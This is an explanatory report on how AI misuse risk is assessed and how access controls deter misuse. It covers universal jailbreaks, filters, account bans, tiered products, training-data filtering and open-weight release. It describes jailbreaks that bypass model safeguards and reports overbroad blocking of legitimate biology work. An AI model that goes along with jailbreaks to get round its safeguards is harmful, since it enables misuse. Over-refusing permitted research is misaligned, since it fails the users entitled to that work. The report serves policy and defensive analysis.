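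Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but wants to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. He doubts the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Reviewing the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR points out that it depended mostly on models failing to show strategic judgement and expert-level ideas in exercises run by people. Such exercises are slow to repeat, and their results depend on how well the participants use the model.

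The results of uplift assessments also depend on the software around the model. The teams that tested Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the product rather than the model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with an AI system whose video and voice interface was less polished than those of the leading public models. A clumsy interface can make a model look less capable than it is. If the company later improves the interface, the model may become more dangerous even if its underlying ability hasn't changed.

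### Why test capability at all?

Companies have good reasons to put capability first. Their thresholds are for catastrophes, and one successful attempt could do more harm than any amount of ordinary misuse. Anthropic states that its policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to its usage rules. When a harm may never have happened, an assessor can at least test what the model does, but can do little more than guess how many people would try to cause it.

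Friction can also disappear much faster than capability. Someone may find a universal jailbreak, a simple trick that gets a model to answer any request despite its safeguards. In the middle column of the table, that would multiply the number of successes by about 12. Thieves might steal the model, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

A company may also lower the barrier on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked because harmful requests are hard to tell from ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. This change would have made an assessment that relied on the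 original blocks out of date, but not a test of the model without safeguards.

Extra effort will not deter some attackers. Anthropic is worried about states that probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes, and a salaried government scientist who loses a day to a refusal can try again the next day.

However, harm can take months to follow even when safeguards are lost overnight. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak with example values, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because the attacks take months. They assume that a developer could fix the problem or restrict access within one month. The three-month figure depends on their chosen inputs, and much faster attacks would not leave the developer enough time to respond.

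Safeguards might fail suddenly, which is also a reason to test models without them. Effort still matters in those tests, because a jailbreak doesn't remove the work that even an unsafeguarded model leaves to its user. In the example, the attacker still needs 12 weeks. The difference between 12 weeks and two days matters a great deal, but a success rate measured over a fixed eight-week trial would not show how long the attacker needs.

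The case for putting capability first is much weaker for common harms. Millions of sexual deepfakes do enormous damage, even though a single one is not a catastrophe as these policies use the term, and making an image generator easier to use will never trigger a threshold set for weapons.

### Measuring effort as well

Researchers could use harmless tasks to measure much of what uplift assessments leave out. They could offer volunteers a flat fee for a demanding project, paid whether or not they continue, and give half of them access to the AI model. The researchers would then record how many people started, how long each took to get a first useful result and when each gave up. Volunteers are not attackers, so the absolute numbers would mean little, but a large difference between the groups would show that the model affects persistence.

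*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* supports part of this idea, arguing that researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing for a single yes-or-no effect. The novice trial gives some support to that view, because the clearest differences appeared in the early steps, not in the final result. But researchers still need statistical tests, because a small study will almost always find some difference between two groups, and without a test nobody can judge whether it is due to chance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to state what their study was large enough to detect, and they should do the same for measures of effort.

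Price and speed are easier to track. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models are cheaper and up to 30% faster than their predecessors. A test that only records whether a task gets done would miss both changes. An assessor could report the price and hours per success alongside the success rate, as AISI did when it gave the cost of breaking into its simulated network.

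Assessors should also test the product that people will get. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with strong safeguards, and Mythos only to approved organisations with looser ones. A test of capability alone would give them the same score. A test under default settings would show what an ordinary user gets from a plain request, how many attempts it takes to get a harmful answer, and whether the answer appears in public. For Grok in December 2025, a morning of such testing would probably have revealed the problem.

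Most importantly, companies can observe real users after release. Red teams measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard, but only records of use can show how long people keep trying. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers keep a red team working throughout deployment, since far more people search for weaknesses once a model is public. AISI, which worked with them, adds that developers may need to revisit their assumptions as threats and models change.

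A company could count the accounts that are refused a clearly harmful request, then record how many try again, how often and for how many days. This would begin to replace the expert survey with data on how much effort people are willing to make. But some of these users are researchers or merely curious, and anyone who switches to another company's model looks the same as someone who has given up. Companies could reduce the second problem by pooling anonymous counts. Even then, the data would mostly describe casual users, so it would be far more useful for estimating fraud or deepfakes than for estimating how patient a would-be mass murderer is.

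## Which AI access controls deter misuse?

A developer could use records of how long people keep trying to judge how strong its barriers need to be, but it would still have to choose between different kinds of barrier. An access control is any measure that affects who can use an AI model, what they can use it for, or how much effort that takes. Refusals, filters, account bans, identity checks and fees add friction. Removing a tool from search results, app stores or adverts makes it less discoverable. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training, or not releasing the model, reduces capability.

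Friction and low discoverability should stop mainly casual users, as they did with motorcycle thieves and booter customers. A loss of capability should stop determined users too, unless they can find an equally capable model.

### Refusals, filters, bans and fees

Most controls that add friction depend on the model running on the developer's computers, so that every request passes through the developer's software. The simplest control is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, which should stop someone who asks once and gives up. Developers also use filters, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can block either. Filters should stop some of the people who reword a request after a refusal.

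Bans are meant to stop users who keep rewording their requests. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system in which the developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to open another account under a new name. In their system, the developer also pays outsiders to report weaknesses and updates the model and its filters every 24 hours.

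A fee deters people who would not pay even a few dollars for what they want. Paying also requires billing details, and CIR points out that these make it harder for banned users to return.

The best public evidence on refusals and filters comes from expert testers. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but finding one now takes much longer for some models and some kinds of request. Of two models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in the later model. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

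Adding several hours to the time misuse takes will stop some people and hardly affect others. Suppose the time rises from 10 minutes to 400, and people's willingness to spend time follows an exponential distribution. If they are willing to spend one hour on average, the share who would persist falls from 85% to about 0.1%. If they are willing to spend 200 hours on average, it falls only from 99.9% to 97%. The less persistent group would also shrink far more under any other realistic assumption.

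However, only the first person has to spend those hours. Anyone who learns of the method later can use it with much less effort until the developer fixes the weakness, so the speed of the fix matters as well as the difficulty of finding the method. On the criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, jailbreaks for mainstream models usually stopped working within a week.

Safeguards also vary between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000, which is nearly half the budget of the best-funded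 novice in Clymer and colleagues' model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes improvements in safeguards mainly to effort and investment rather than to more capable models. If that is right, companies with weak safeguards could improve them greatly by spending more on them.

Even extensive testing can miss a serious weakness. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none (Claims Journal, 2026). Within about three weeks, the US government had imposed export controls over a technique that bypassed the safeguards, and Anthropic had withdrawn and restored the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The technique may not have been universal, so the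 testers did not necessarily miss a universal jailbreak.

None of these tests measures how many attackers gave up. Grok's paywall and filter are the closest thing to a field test, and abuse on X fell sharply after X introduced them. No AI company seems to have published evidence of how much misuse account bans and identity checks prevent. The case for them rests on analogy. For example, when PayPal closed the accounts of booter services, most of their customers did not switch to Bitcoin.

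### One model, two products

A developer can also give different people different versions of the same model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, which has stronger safeguards.

When a filter flags a request to Fable, the user usually gets an answer from an older and weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most of the company's applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. This fallback combines friction with a loss of capability. An attacker who can't get past the filter gets no more help than the weaker model gives. An honest user who triggers it by mistake still gets an answer, which is less frustrating than a refusal.

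The filters seem to interfere little with most scientific work. On a test of AI agents doing scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to the tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervene. But no comparable public figure shows how many would-be attackers the two-product arrangement stops.

Both products use the same model, so anyone who gets past Fable's filters has much of what Anthropic reserves for approved organisations. The approval process checks who a customer is but can't guarantee what every employee will do, so Anthropic also monitors how customers use both products.

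Not releasing a model is the strictest control. It should prevent misuse by anyone outside the company who doesn't steal the model, but usually not for long. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos-class model to only a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company released a public version less than three months later. Nobody has shown that the delay prevented any particular attack. The delay was partly meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses first, and attacks that fail because of those fixes leave little trace.

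### Making harmful tools harder to find

Search engines, app stores and advertising companies can keep a harmful tool from people who are not looking for it, or not looking hard. Hiding general chatbots this way makes no sense, because almost everyone has heard of them. It could work for specialised tools such as nudification apps, because their makers need a steady supply of new customers.

There is no direct evidence yet that making AI tools harder to find reduces misuse. Apple and Google have removed dozens of nudification apps, but nobody has reported whether people made fewer fake nudes as a result. The closest evidence is from booters, which are sites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Police search adverts seem to have discouraged newcomers, and booters that reopened got far fewer visits than the ones police had seized.

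Ding and colleagues describe current efforts against sexual deepfakes as a game of whack-a-mole, in which a new app soon replaces each one that disappears. They blame this partly on measures that target one technology at a time. Removing an app from search results, for example, doesn't affect the online communities where beginners learn from experienced users. Still, a replacement app has to attract customers again. If search engines, app stores and advertisers all refused to list such apps, each new one would start with a much smaller audience.

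### Taking a skill out of a model

Developers can also try to make a model worse at a dangerous task by leaving relevant material out of its training. This should affect both casual and determined users, and it doesn't depend on recognising a harmful request. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro and measured the result, which few developers have done.

Moonshot noticed that its model got better at attacking software as training continued, though the company had not intended this. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training, where the model practised tasks and learned from its results. Moonshot removed both for the public version and kept the general programming material.

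It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and gave it three attempts to produce a working exploit for each flaw. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the public version on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had succeeded on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the material reduced the improvement over K3 by only about a sixth.

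The cut may act more like friction than a loss of capability. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the public version would need about 2.4 attempts per success and the other version about 1.8, a difference an attacker could make up with a few more runs. But real tasks vary in difficulty, and the public version may be unable to complete some of them however many times it is run.

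The most likely reason for the small effect is that writing an exploit uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming and debugging, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may work better when the danger comes from specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch without texts related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without making them worse at unrelated tasks, and the gap persisted through a good deal of later training on the subject. But the models could still use such information if a user or a search tool supplied it. They were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

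Moonshot wanted only to avoid extending what freely available models could do. By its own measure it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. With the security material, K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score. But removing the material did little to reduce what attackers could do overall, because anyone who found K3.1 Pro too weak could use DeepSeek's model.

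### What remains once the weights are public

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, the files that contain the trained model, in early November. Most access controls no longer restrict people who can run a model's weights themselves.

| Control | What happens once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Users can remove them with further training |
| Filters, bans, identity checks and fees | They apply only to people who use a company's hosted copy |
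| Removal from search results and app stores | It may slow newcomers, but copies can spread |
| Filtering of training data | It stays in place until someone retrains the model or releases a better one |
| Withholding the model | It is over, and nobody can reverse the release |

Training-data filtering therefore survives best, though it gave K3.1 Pro little protection to begin with. The model's refusals may not have protected much either. TechInformed reports that British and American government testers found that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

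Some friction remains because the models are so large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than 40 times as much as a good laptop has. Most people would have to rent powerful servers or use a company that runs the model for them, and that company could add its own filters. This obstacle will shrink as smaller models improve.

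In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why AI capabilities spread even without open release. The cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling because computing gets cheaper and developers learn to train models with less of it. As a result, more people can afford a given capability (which they call the access effect). Anyone who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model (the performance effect), so the best-funded developers can reach capabilities that nobody had before.

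Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model that can break into a well-defended network costs $300 million today, and that the cost falls by two-thirds every year. Training the same model would cost about $33 million after two years and less than $4 million after four, which a large criminal group might be able to afford. A developer that spent $300 million two years from now could train a model that would cost $2.7 billion to train today.

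Open-weight release makes the access effect much more sudden. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can use its capabilities for the cost of running a copy, without paying to train one.

Safeguards deter less misuse over time, even if nobody weakens them, because an attacker needs only the easiest route that works. If it takes 100 hours to get past a closed model's filters and 20 hours to set up an equally capable open model, the filters no longer deter anyone who knows about the open one. Safeguards on a closed model therefore protect a capability for roughly as long as open models lack it.

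The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models now trail closed ones by only four to seven months in cybersecurity. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, which is compatible with that estimate. GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, was available by late October 2026. If the same lag held, an open-weight model would match it by about the end of May 2027.

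The performance effect shows up in the hardest tests. In an evaluation by the American standards agency NIST, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in a part of Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) attributes closed models' remaining lead more to reliability over long operations than to knowledge. New dangers therefore tend to appear first in models whose developers can still control access.

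Safeguards on closed models might also lengthen the lag. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain K3's weak hacking scores, because Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of those answers. Even if this explanation is right, the benefit did not last, since further training soon raised Moonshot's own hacking score from 33% to over 80%.

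A delay of a few months is most valuable when defenders can use it. Security teams with early access to a model can find and fix flaws, and attackers who later get open models can't exploit a flaw that everyone has patched. The delay helps victims of sexual deepfakes much less, because there is nothing comparable to patch. In biology, new defences such as vaccines may take longer to prepare than the delay lasts. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available, either by building defences or by intervening in how the capabilities spread.

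### Who bears the cost

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the people a filter stops may be innocent. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's statement that fewer than 5% of sessions with Fable 5 triggered a switch to a weaker model. If the figure was 5% and one session in 100,000 was a serious attempt to do harm, the filters would flag 50,000 of every million sessions and catch at most ten attempts. That is at least 5,000 flagged sessions for each attempt caught.

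Biologists have been among the worst affected by Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards in August but acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Useful work can involve dangerous substances. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic's filters also block some requests that are very likely harmless, to leave a margin of safety. The company says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would have inconvenienced everyone else too.

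Hiding a limit can make it harder to study and evade. But a hidden limit can be worse for an honest user than an open refusal, because the user may rely on a poor answer without knowing it was restricted. Anthropic originally limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling users when the limits applied, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After AI researchers objected, the company apologised and made the restrictions visible, according to Fortune (2026).

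Monitoring reduces users' privacy somewhat. Anthropic keeps Fable and Mythos users' data for 30 days by default so it can look for misuse. Forrester warns businesses that governments might be able to see that data. Anthropic is developing a business version of its monitoring that would leave prompts and answers on the customer's own systems, but individual users would not benefit from it.

Approval schemes favour people at recognised institutions. When Anthropic expanded its early-access programme for security work, it added about 150 organisations in just over fifteen countries. After the export controls on Mythos 5, it restored access first to a group of American organisations. An independent researcher, or a hospital in a country with few AI customers, may have just as good a reason to use the model but find it much harder to get approval. Fees have a similar effect, since a subscription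 that a well-paid abuser hardly notices may be too expensive for a student in a poor country.

Safeguards may also displace misuse, since FAR.AI's hundredfold range of costs means that someone who fails with the best-protected model may succeed cheaply with another. The effect of displacement depends on the task. A weaker model is usually good enough for a sexual deepfake or a routine scam, so strict safeguards at one company may only send the abuser to a competitor. But a weaker model may fail against a well-defended network, so moving attackers to it could reduce harm, much as people who lose access to one suicide method often survive because they switch to a less lethal one.

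Critics can therefore argue that access controls burden honest users now, while determined attackers need only wait a few months or choose another service. Controls can even favour attackers if defenders lack the same tools. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review, and that capability should spread gradually. Maier takes this argument seriously but notes that outsiders can't check Moonshot's claim that it trails the closed models, because the claim depends on an internal test. The case for openness is strongest when defenders can act on what they find, and weaker for small organisations that take months to install a patch and will face attackers using these tools before then.

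Even imperfect access controls can deter many people, because most known misuse is by those who won't go to much trouble. Controls may not stop the rare, determined attacker, but the developer of a hosted model has a chance to notice repeated attempts and tell the authorities. The developer can also relax a control that proves too strict, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology blocks, or tighten one that proves too weak. Moonshot can't adjust the controls on copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.
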